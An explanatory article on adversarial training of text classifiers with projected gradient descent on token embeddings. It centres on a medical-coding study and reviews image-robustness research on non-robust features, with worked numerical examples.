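# Adversarial training of text classifiers with projected gradient descent on token embeddings

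## Text classifiers, token embeddings and adversarial examples

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. In its best-known form, an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered input. Researchers developed PGD training for image classifiers, where the alteration is a slight change in the brightness of the pixels. Text has no pixels, so researchers adapt the method to text classifiers, which assign labels to documents, by altering token embeddings, the numbers the model uses to represent words.

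In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) trained a text classifier that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient leaves the hospital. A human coder who reviews the suggested codes has to find the supporting passage among thousands of words. The researchers therefore wanted the model to point to the evidence for its suggestions, and they asked whether adversarial training improves these pointers.

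### From a sentence to a loss

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or word pieces. It might split the sentence "Admitted with severe pneumonia." into *Admitted*, *with*, *severe*, *pneum*, *onia* and the full stop. Each token has an index in the model's vocabulary, so at this stage the sentence is a row of six integers. These integers are only labels, so tokens 4,016 and 4,017 need not be similar.

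The model then looks up each index in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row for a token is its embedding, a vector of D numbers learned in training. Stacking the embeddings for all N tokens of a text gives an array X with N rows and D columns. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) used D = 256 for film reviews in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, to their knowledge the first work to improve a text model by adversarial training. The average review had 239 words, so its X held about 61,000 numbers.

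All computation after X is continuous. In the medical-coding model, an encoder (a neural network already trained on biomedical articles and clinical notes) turns X into a second N × D array, whose row for *onia* also carries information about the neighbouring tokens. A decoder combines these rows, with different weights for each code, and outputs one probability per code. The probabilities need not add up to one because a patient can have several diagnoses at once.

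The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct labels. Edin and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which adds −ln p for each code that belongs to the text and −ln(1 − p) for each code that does not. For example, if there were only two codes, pneumonia (correct) and hip fracture (incorrect), and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33.

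Ordinary training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's parameters. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to X, which PGD uses. This gradient is an N × D array, like X. Its entry in row 5, column 12 is the rate at which the loss would rise if the twelfth number in the embedding of *onia* were increased slightly, with the model's parameters held fixed.

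### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted a photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The change was invisible to people, but it caused GoogLeNet, an image classifier, to label the picture "gibbon" instead of "panda" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

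The pattern of ups and downs was far from random. The authors computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, kept only the signs, and multiplied them by a small number ε:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and η the change to the image. Each pixel's value changes in whichever direction raises the loss. They called this the fast gradient sign method.

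Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, to explain why such tiny changes matter. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The total grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, ten inputs produce a shift of 0.01, while sixty thousand, roughly the size of the average film review above, produce a shift of 60. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same arithmetic to work. They cite the success of such a simple attack as evidence. It made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

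Random noise has much less effect than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel out. Training on digits with random noise added to every pixel barely helped, and the network still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial images. Training on adversarial images reduced a similar network's error to 17.9%.

### The min-max problem and projected gradient descent

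Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the training into one formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is to find, with the model fixed, the noise δ within a permitted set S that maximizes the loss. The outer problem is to find parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data (E stands for that average). In their main experiments, S is a box containing every δ whose l-infinity norm, the largest absolute value among its entries, is at most ε. Each coordinate can move by up to ε independently of the others.

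The attraction of the formula is that a small worst-case loss on an input leaves no permitted change that could fool the model there. Unfortunately, nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, and PGD is an approximation to it. (The name is a little confusing. The algorithm descends on the negative of the loss, which means that it climbs the loss.) For one training example it runs as follows:

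1. Draw a random starting noise δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point, x + δ.
3. Add a fixed step α to each entry of δ where the gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Clip: set any entry above ε back to ε, and any entry below −ε back to −ε. This is the "projection", since it moves δ to the nearest point of the box.
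5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.
6. Hold δ fixed and update the model's parameters with an ordinary training step on x + δ.

The fast gradient sign method is one round of PGD, starting from zero noise, with α = ε. Kurakin and colleagues had already replaced the one large step with several small ones under the same clipping, which gave better attacks according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step examples with a large ε overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD.

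For the digits they set ε = 0.3 and took 40 steps of size 0.01. An ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% after the one-step attack. Their PGD-trained network got 89.3% right against the hardest version of PGD they ran on it, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, where the PGD-trained network got 87.3% right on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

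PGD searches in small steps, so it could miss much worse noise elsewhere in the box. To test this, the authors restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The searches ended in many different places, but at nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would not do much better on those images, although the authors concede that it cannot rule out isolated points with much higher loss. The experiment also covered only images.

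Step 6 also has a gap, because it ignores how the worst-case noise changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies ignoring this change when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact, but neither condition holds here. The step is justified instead by the observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

### Two steps by hand

In this example, the input x = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) has correct label 1, and the model is a logistic regression with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5). The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products to get a score, and converts the score to a probability. The score is 1.25, the probability of the correct label is 0.777, and the loss is −ln 0.777 = 0.252. The example uses ε = 0.1 and α = 0.08.

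| Stage | δ | x + δ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | (0, 0, 0) | (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) | 1.25 | 0.252 |
| Random start | (0.05, −0.02, −0.06) | (0.55, −0.22, 0.04) | 1.34 | 0.233 |
| After step one | (−0.03, 0.06, −0.10) | (0.47, −0.14, 0.00) | 1.08 | 0.292 |
| After step two | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | (0.40, −0.10, 0.00) | 0.90 | 0.341 |

The random start happens to make the example easier for the model to classify. The gradient of the loss there is (−0.42, 0.21, −0.10). Moving each entry of δ by 0.08 in the direction of its gradient's sign gives (−0.03, 0.06, −0.14), and clipping brings the last entry back to −0.10. The signs are the same in the second step, which gives (−0.11, 0.14, −0.18) before clipping and (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) after it, a corner of the box where a third step would leave δ unchanged.

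For this model, the corner is the exact maximum of the loss. The worst noise lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, so the score falls from 1.25 to 0.90. One step of size ε from zero would have reached the same corner. Repeated steps help in deep networks, where the signs of the gradient can change between steps.

Next, training on the noisy point with a learning rate of 1 adds (0.116, −0.029, 0) to the weights. The third weight doesn't change because the third input was small enough for the permitted noise to cancel it. Training on the clean input would have raised that weight by 0.022.

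### Why text needs a detour

Gradient-based attacks that make small changes to pixels do not work directly on words. Changing a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121 leaves the image looking the same, but replacing token 4,017 with token 4,018 puts an unrelated word into the sentence. Representing each word as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at the word's index, does not solve the problem. One can compute a gradient with respect to this vector, but a small step along it gives something like 0.99 in one position and 0.01 in another, which does not correspond to any word. Even a one-word edit can change a text's meaning drastically, as when deleting "no" turns "no pneumonia" into "pneumonia".

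Miyato and colleagues got round this by leaving the words alone and adding the noise one stage later, to the embeddings. In the notation of the medical-coding study the inner problem becomes

max over δ of L(f(X + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the rest of the model and δ is now an array of the same N × D shape as X. The encoder can process X + δ for any δ whatsoever, so gradients, small steps and clipping all carry over. (Edin and colleagues keep the noise inside the box with a tanh function rather than by clipping.) The advantage of worst-case noise over random noise seems to carry over as well. On film reviews, every adversarial method that Miyato and colleagues tried beat every version with random noise in its place.

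The drawback is that the noisy point X + δ usually corresponds to no text. The vocabulary occupies a finite number of points in the D-dimensional space, and the rows of X + δ will almost never all land on those points, so nobody could type a sentence that produces it. An altered photograph, by contrast, is still a photograph that an attacker could upload. Because the altered embedding corresponds to no word, and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, Miyato and colleagues offered their method only as a regulariser, to make the classifier smoother and more accurate on ordinary text. A classifier that withstands embedding noise may still fail on a reworded sentence.

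### Explaining a prediction token by token

Gradients with respect to the embeddings can also help explain a model's predictions. A feature attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on a prediction. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on attribution methods for image classifiers, begins with the linear case, where the gradient of the output with respect to an input is that input's weight. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the input's contribution. In the three-number example, the contributions are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.05, which add up to the score of 1.25. In a deep network, the gradient describes the model only near the given input, so the products are a rougher guide, and Nielsen and colleagues warn that noisy gradients can attribute predictions to irrelevant features.

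A token has D numbers where a coder wants one. Edin and colleagues therefore multiply the embedding Xₙ of token n, entry by entry, by the gradient of the model's output fⱼ for code j, and take the Euclidean length of the result:

aₙ = ‖ Xₙ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂Xₙ ‖₂

The symbol ⊙ stands for the entry-by-entry product. Because aₙ is a length, it is never negative, so it gives the strength of a token's influence but not its direction. For the pneumonia code and the sentence above, a coder would hope for high scores on *pneum* and *onia*.

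An explanation is plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people regard as the evidence, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used. If a classifier had learned to suggest the pneumonia code whenever a certain ward's name appeared in the summary, a faithful explanation would highlight the ward's name, but no coder would find it convincing. Edin and colleagues hoped that adversarial training would change the model itself so that it stopped relying on irrelevant words, which would then no longer appear in its explanations.

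## Why adversarial training might change what a model relies on

The hope that adversarial training would make a classifier rely less on irrelevant words comes from research on images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that a model trained to withstand small changes to its input uses different features from an ordinary model. A feature is any quantity computable from the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word.

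### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues first made the argument with an invented classification task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, x₁, equals y with probability p (0.95 in their example) and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is normally distributed with mean η·y and variance 1, where η is small. Any one of these weak inputs predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their average predicts it very accurately.

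For example, with d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the average of the weak inputs has a mean of 0.04·y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if it falls at least four standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that uses only this average is right more than 99.99% of the time. The strong input x₁ is right only 95% of the time, so ordinary training favours the weak inputs.

Suppose an adversary may move every input by up to ε = 2η = 0.08. Shifting each weak input by 0.08 towards the wrong label changes the mean of their average from 0.04·y to −0.04·y, and the same classifier is then wrong more than 99.99% of the time. A shift of the same size moves x₁ from 1 to 0.92, so its sign stays the same.

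A cleverer classifier would not escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of r has an accuracy of at most r·p/(1 − p) under this attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data is right at most 19% of the time under attack. The proof comes down to counting conflicts:

- In 5% of ordinary cases, x₁ points to the wrong label while the weak inputs come from the right one. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all cases must follow the weak inputs in at least four fifths of these conflicts.
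- The attack turns the other 95% of cases into conflicts as well, with the weak inputs now on the wrong side. The classifier has no way to distinguish these from the ordinary conflicts, so it follows the weak inputs at least four fifths of the time and gets at most 0.2 × 95% = 19% right.
- In the remaining 5%, every input now points to the wrong label.

Adversarial training raises accuracy under attack by changing which input features the classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a linear support vector machine on their task, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on ordinary data but less than 1% under attack. Training on the worst-case noise gives 95% on both, which is the accuracy the classifier would get from the feature x₁ alone. More data would not recover the lost accuracy, because the loss comes from the task itself.

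A similar pattern appeared in linear classifiers that separate handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a certain level.

The argument is looser for deep networks. A model is invariant to a set of changes if its output barely changes under any of them. Tsipras and colleagues reason that a network with a small loss under all the permitted changes must have become invariant to them, so adversarial training lets researchers choose an invariance to build in. For images, human vision already has this invariance, since people don't notice small changes to pixels. In experiments that Tsipras and colleagues call exploratory, the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other recognisable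 parts of the picture, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

### Learning from noise alone

The toy task shows only that features of this kind are possible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for them in real photographs. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary data, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst permitted noise:

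useful: E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label on ordinary data but not under the worst noise. In the toy task, x₁ is robust because its correlation only drops from 0.90 to 0.82 under that noise. Each weak input is non-robust because its correlation goes from 0.04 to −0.04.

Their first experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a target class and used PGD to find noise that made the classifier assign the image to that class. They bounded the noise by its Euclidean length (the l2 norm) instead of coordinate by coordinate. They then gave the altered image the target label, so a picture that still obviously showed a dog might be labelled "frog".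 They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
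| Altered images, each class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. With random targets, the noise might contain a little of the target class's visible appearance, and a later analysis by Goh found that such leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy. In the last row, every label moves to the next class, so a network that had learned to recognise the visible objects would have shifted every test label by one and scored close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned patterns from the noise that also occur in unmodified photographs.

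This is good evidence that useful non-robust features exist in image data. It is weaker evidence about how much an ordinary classifier depends on them, because an ordinary classifier trains on correctly labeled images and can also use their visible content. Ilyas and colleagues also say that adversarial examples may have other causes.

In their second experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They adversarially trained a network and recorded the activations of its second-to-last layer for each training image. For each image x, they took an unrelated picture, adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x, and gave it x's label. The resulting "robustified" set should preserve what the adversarially trained network uses and scramble the rest. They trained a new network on this set without adversarial noise. As a control, they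 built a second set from the activations of an ordinary network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | Noise length up to 0.25 | Noise length up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

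Comparing the last two rows shows that the choice of training data alone can give a network some robustness. But most of the robustness from adversarial training did not carry over. At the larger noise bound, accuracy was 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for adversarial training. The robustified images also came from an adversarially trained network, so the experiment doesn't show how to find robust features without adversarial training.

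If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a faithful explanation of an ordinary classifier has to include non-robust features, even though they look like noise to people. They conclude that an explanation can be both meaningful and faithful only if training changes the model.

### Other sources of adversarial examples

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. One comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised the possibility that the relabelled images simply pass the first network's behaviour on to the second. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works between networks with different architectures, which rules out a copy of the weights. The hypothesis itself predicts that the second network will inherit the first one's features.

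Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. He trained ten other networks on the same images and searched for noise that would fool the target network but not the other ten. A pattern that belonged to the target class would tend to influence all the networks, so this search tends to avoid such patterns. With an l-infinity bound of 8/255, his noise fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD noise.

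He then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting each label to the next class. A network trained on his examples classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, so it had learned nothing useful from the noise. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples got 23.7% right. Even this network gave the shifted label more often, for 40.4% of the images, which suggests it had learned more from the visible objects than from the noise. Ilyas and colleagues report the opposite for their own networks, so the strength of the effect seems to depend on the details of the attack.

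Nakkiran's other example has no non-robust features, at least under any definition that depends only on the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 such images was also robust after one pass through the data. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Fitting the wrong labels apparently forced the network to bend its decision boundary close to ordinary images. Edin and colleagues describe manual medical coding as error-prone, so their training labels may well contain similar mistakes.

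In their response to Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist and say they never claimed that non-robust features were the only cause. They add that his examples partly support their account, since the noise that carried no useful feature also failed to transfer to other networks. Both points seem right, which suggests that PGD noise exploits both real patterns and accidents of the particular network. This is a problem for anyone who wants better explanations, because training away the accidents also raises robust accuracy, so a model can become more robust without using different evidence.

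In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's output and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy on ordinary images. Across these three methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

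This objection matters less for a medical-coding classifier. Edin and colleagues train on labelled summaries, so their classifier could still take a shortcut that works only for label prediction. Li and colleagues' second result is a stronger challenge to the original account. They used AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, on networks trained on robustified images and found little robustness. In one comparison with an l-infinity bound of 4/255, accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. They infer that adversarial vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data.

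More recent research suggests that superposition may contribute to adversarial vulnerability. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be orthogonal, so changing one feature disturbs the readings of others. For example, if two features have unit-length directions at an angle of 60 degrees, raising the first by 0.2 raises the reading of the second by 0.1. An attacker can add up many such disturbances. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in small networks, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

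In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea in small networks where they could calculate the most damaging noise from the arrangement of the features. PGD found nearly the same noise, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, so that no features had to share a dimension, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. They also cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), in which Gorton and Lewis found that intervening on superposition can control vulnerability.

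The evidence from larger image classifiers is more mixed. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the overlap between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and they leave open how adversarial training rearranges the features.

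On this account, the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. Adversarial training could then work by making the network's representations of features more separate, while the model still uses all of them. A classifier that relied on a ward's name before adversarial training might rely on it just as much afterwards, with less interference from other words.

### Non-robust features and irrelevant words

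Edin and colleagues based their hypothesis about irrelevant words on the idea that adversarial examples often arise from non-robust features. They note that the link between robustness and plausible explanations remains unclear for text, mainly because tokens differ so much from pixels. Under their hypothesis, an irrelevant token is a kind of non-robust feature, meaning one that small noise can reverse. But a token is irrelevant if a coder would not accept it as evidence, regardless of how easy it is to disturb.

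The toy task shows that adversarial training can make a classifier far more robust while making its explanations worse. Suppose that x₁ records whether a discharge summary names the respiratory ward, which agrees with the pneumonia code 95% of the time, and that the weak inputs are thousands of slight cues in the wording, many of them medically meaningful. The mathematics is unchanged, so adversarial training produces a classifier that uses the ward's name and ignores the medical cues.

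Whether something like this happens in a real model depends on the distances between embeddings. Suppose two ward names have the four-number embeddings (0.30, −0.20, 0.10, 0.25) and (−0.10, 0.20, −0.15, −0.05), and the noise bound is ε = 0.05. The embeddings differ by 0.40 in each of the first two coordinates, so noise could not make them meet unless ε were at least 0.20. A classifier that flips the sign of the second coordinate and adds all four gives scores of 0.85 and −0.50. The worst-case noise moves each score towards zero by 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, leaving 0.65 and −0.30. The classifier can still separate the two wards, so the adversarial loss does little to reduce its reliance on their names.

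Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so "acute" and "chronic" may be close together even though they can call for different codes. If ε is large enough for a perturbation to make one resemble the other, PGD training discourages the model from using a distinction that a coder needs. Ward names also appear in similar contexts, so training may discourage the model from telling some of them apart too. The outcome depends on the embedding table and on ε, and neither contains information about medical relevance.

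Images avoid much of this difficulty because people know that a slightly brighter pixel doesn't change what a picture shows, which justifies the box of permitted noise. Tsipras and colleagues base their case for human-like features on this match between permitted noise and human perception, and they describe the choice of permitted changes as specific to each domain. People don't read embeddings, so a box around an embedding has no comparable justification.

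There is still a reasonable case for Edin and colleagues' hypothesis. A discharge summary runs to thousands of words, and a classifier may pick up faint correlations from many of them, such as headings, punctuation and a doctor's habitual phrases. These correlations resemble the weak inputs in the toy task, and small noise spread over the whole text could reverse their combined effect. PGD training also discourages steep responses to any token, including a ward's name, because a steeper response lets the same noise do more damage. But it discourages them for relevant and irrelevant words alike, and a word that predicts the code well can still be useful enough for the model to respond steeply to it. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible if the irrelevant words in the explanations each have a small influence than if the model depends on a few distinctive ones.

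Other training methods define the invariance in terms of words. A researcher can require the prediction to stay the same when one ward's name replaces another, however far apart their embeddings are. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes a related study on fairness, which examined whether guaranteed robustness to word substitutions makes text classifiers treat groups more equally. Token masking, one of the two alternatives to PGD that Edin and colleagues tried, hides most of the input and trains the model to make the same predictions without it. This directly penalizes reliance on a distinctive irrelevant word if the mask hides that word.

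An experiment with planted words could separate sensitivity to noise from reliance on irrelevant words. A researcher would insert one of two meaningless marker words into every training summary, so that the marker matches the presence or absence of the pneumonia code 95% of the time. The two markers' embeddings would be close enough for the noise to make them identical in one version of the data, and much too far apart for that in another. After ordinary and PGD training, the researcher would swap the markers in the test summaries and count how many predictions change, and would measure robustness to embedding noise separately.

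If PGD training reduces reliance on irrelevant words in general, swapping the markers should affect predictions less after training for both pairs. If it removes only reliance on differences that the embedding noise can reverse, swapping should matter less only for the close pair. The distant pair should still affect predictions, even when the classifier passes every test with embedding noise.

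## Choosing where the noise goes and how large it may be

In the ward-name example, noise could make two words look the same to the model only if the bound on its size was large compared with the distance between their embeddings. Before training, a researcher has to decide where in the model to add the noise, which tokens to add it to, how to measure its size and how much to allow.

### Where in the model

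Edin and colleagues use the encoder RoBERTa-PM, a medical version of the language model RoBERTa. Before the first layer, models of this kind add a position embedding to each token embedding to encode where the token stands in the text. They then apply layer normalisation, which rescales each token's D numbers to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a variant of PGD training for language models, adds noise to the word-piece embeddings but not to the position embeddings. In a model that sums the two, adding noise δ to a token embedding w has the same effect as adding it to the position embedding p, because (w + δ) + p = w + (p + δ).

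Noise added before layer normalisation has more effect on tokens whose embeddings have a small standard deviation, while noise added afterwards has the same scale for every token. If a token's summed embedding has a standard deviation of 0.05, layer normalisation multiplies it by 20, so noise of 0.001 becomes 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise becomes 0.005. Edin and colleagues add noise to the token embeddings, which in RoBERTa come before the normalisation.

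In a study of which words a model relies on, the input embeddings are a better place for noise than a hidden layer. In a hidden layer, the encoder has already mixed information from neighbouring tokens, so a row no longer stands for one word. Edin and colleagues suspect that their encoder stores information about the surrounding text in the rows of punctuation marks, and that the location varies between training runs. A bound on a hidden row would limit changes to whatever the encoder happened to store there.

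Dropout randomly sets some numbers to zero during training. Miyato and colleagues got their best results by applying it to the embeddings before computing the noise.

### Which tokens receive noise

Texts in a training batch differ in length, so software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the model ignores. Noise on padding is harmless if the bound applies to each number separately, but it can use up part of the allowance if the bound limits the total length of the noise. If a 20-token text is padded to 100 tokens and every token gets random noise of equal size, the noise on the real tokens starts at 45% of the permitted length (the square root of one fifth). Setting the noise on padding to zero before measuring the total length avoids this.

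Whether to add noise to start and end tokens is less clear. The model reads them, but rewording a document can't change them. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, reran the method of Miyato and colleagues and looked for the word that each token's noise pointed towards most closely. In one review, the noise on the end token pointed towards *Analyze*. In the medical-coding study, the N rows of noise include the start and end tokens, so both receive it.

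Punctuation also receives noise. In the test summaries where coders had marked the evidence, 32.2% of all tokens contained no letter or digit, compared with 5.8% of the tokens in the marked passages. Nearly a third of the noise rows therefore fall on tokens that are rarely evidence, which suits the aim of making the classifier ignore such tokens.

Very long texts may need a cut-off. Miyato and colleagues added noise only to the first and last 400 words of a text, and Edin and colleagues truncated each summary at 6,000 tokens.

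### How the bound spreads the noise

The l-infinity norm limits each number in the noise. One alternative is to limit the Euclidean (l2) length of each token's noise, and another is to limit the l2 length of the noise for the whole text. With the same ε, they allow very different amounts of noise:

| Bound | Farthest one token can move | Farthest the whole text can move |
|---|---|---|
| Every number at most ε | ε√D | ε√(N·D) |
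| Each token's length at most ε | ε | ε√N |
| Whole text's length at most ε | ε | ε |

With a whole-text bound, all tokens share one limit, so on average each can move less in a longer text. If ε = 1 and all tokens move equally far, each moves 0.22 in a 20-token text but only 0.022 in a 2,000-token text. Sato and colleagues used this type of bound with ε = 5 for film reviews averaging about 240 words and for snippets averaging 20. If the noise is spread evenly, each word moves about 0.32 in the average review and 1.12 in the average snippet.

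Under a whole-text bound, a few tokens can also receive most of the noise. Suppose a text has two tokens whose loss gradients have lengths of 1 and 0.1. With a whole-text bound of ε = 1, a single step along the gradient moves the first token by 0.995 and the second by 0.0995. With a per-token bound of 1, the step would move both by 1. With an l-infinity bound, the worst noise typically moves every number by the full ε, as in the three-number example.

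The choice of norm therefore affects what the model learns to ignore. For small noise, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

- l-infinity: ε times the sum of the absolute values of all gradient entries
- l2 per token: ε times the sum of the tokens' gradient lengths
- l2 over the whole text: ε times the length of the entire gradient

A penalty on the gradient's absolute values tends to push small entries to zero, while a penalty on its overall length mostly shrinks the large ones. The l-infinity bound used by Edin and colleagues is therefore a sensible way to discourage reliance on thousands of weak cues. A per-token bound may be better still, because its penalty can reduce a whole token's gradient to zero. A whole-text bound is close to input gradient regularisation, another method they tried, which directly penalises the length of the entire gradient.

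### Why Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings

If the embeddings are trainable, training can lower the worst-case loss under a fixed noise bound just by making the embeddings larger. Suppose two words are 0.4 apart and the noise can move each of them by 0.1. If training multiplies every embedding by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, the predictions on ordinary text stay the same. But the words are now 4 apart and the noise has a tenth of its former effect, so the worst-case loss falls.

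Miyato and colleagues closed this loophole by replacing each embedding vₖ with a normalised version:

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) and Var(v) are the mean and variance of each coordinate over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training texts. Suppose three words make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the text, and their first coordinates are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the normalised values are 0.14, −1.29 and 1.57. Multiplying the original values by 10 also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 10, so the normalised values stay the same.

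Zhu and colleagues deliberately leave this step out, and Edin and colleagues do not mention such a step. RoBERTa's layer normalisation does not help, because it comes after the noise is added. It even makes it easier for training to weaken the noise by enlarging the embeddings. If training multiplies the token and position embeddings by 10, layer normalisation removes that factor, so the noise loses nine tenths of its effect without any change to later weights.

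This shows that the loophole exists, but fine-tuning a pre-trained model may not exploit it. A researcher can check by comparing the average embedding length before and after training. Normalising a pre-trained embedding table would give the encoder inputs unlike those it was trained on, so it is probably better to leave the table unchanged and set ε as a fraction of the embeddings' current standard deviation.

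### Pointing the noise towards real words

To make the noise readable as a change of words, Sato and colleagues let each token's embedding move only along the lines between it and the embeddings of other words. They scaled each direction to length one and used the loss gradient to choose its weight. To save computation, they considered only the ten nearest words. They bounded the weights over the whole text, with ε = 15, compared with 5 for unrestricted noise.

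They compared the test error of the two methods on five datasets:

| Dataset | No adversarial noise | Unrestricted noise | Noise along word directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film review snippets) | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

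The restriction mostly didn't hurt accuracy, although Sato and colleagues had expected it to. The gains are modest. The Rotten Tomatoes test set has 1,066 snippets, so an improvement of 1.6 percentage points means about 17 more classified correctly. Moving words towards randomly chosen neighbours gave an error of 6.69% on IMDB, so the gradient still matters.

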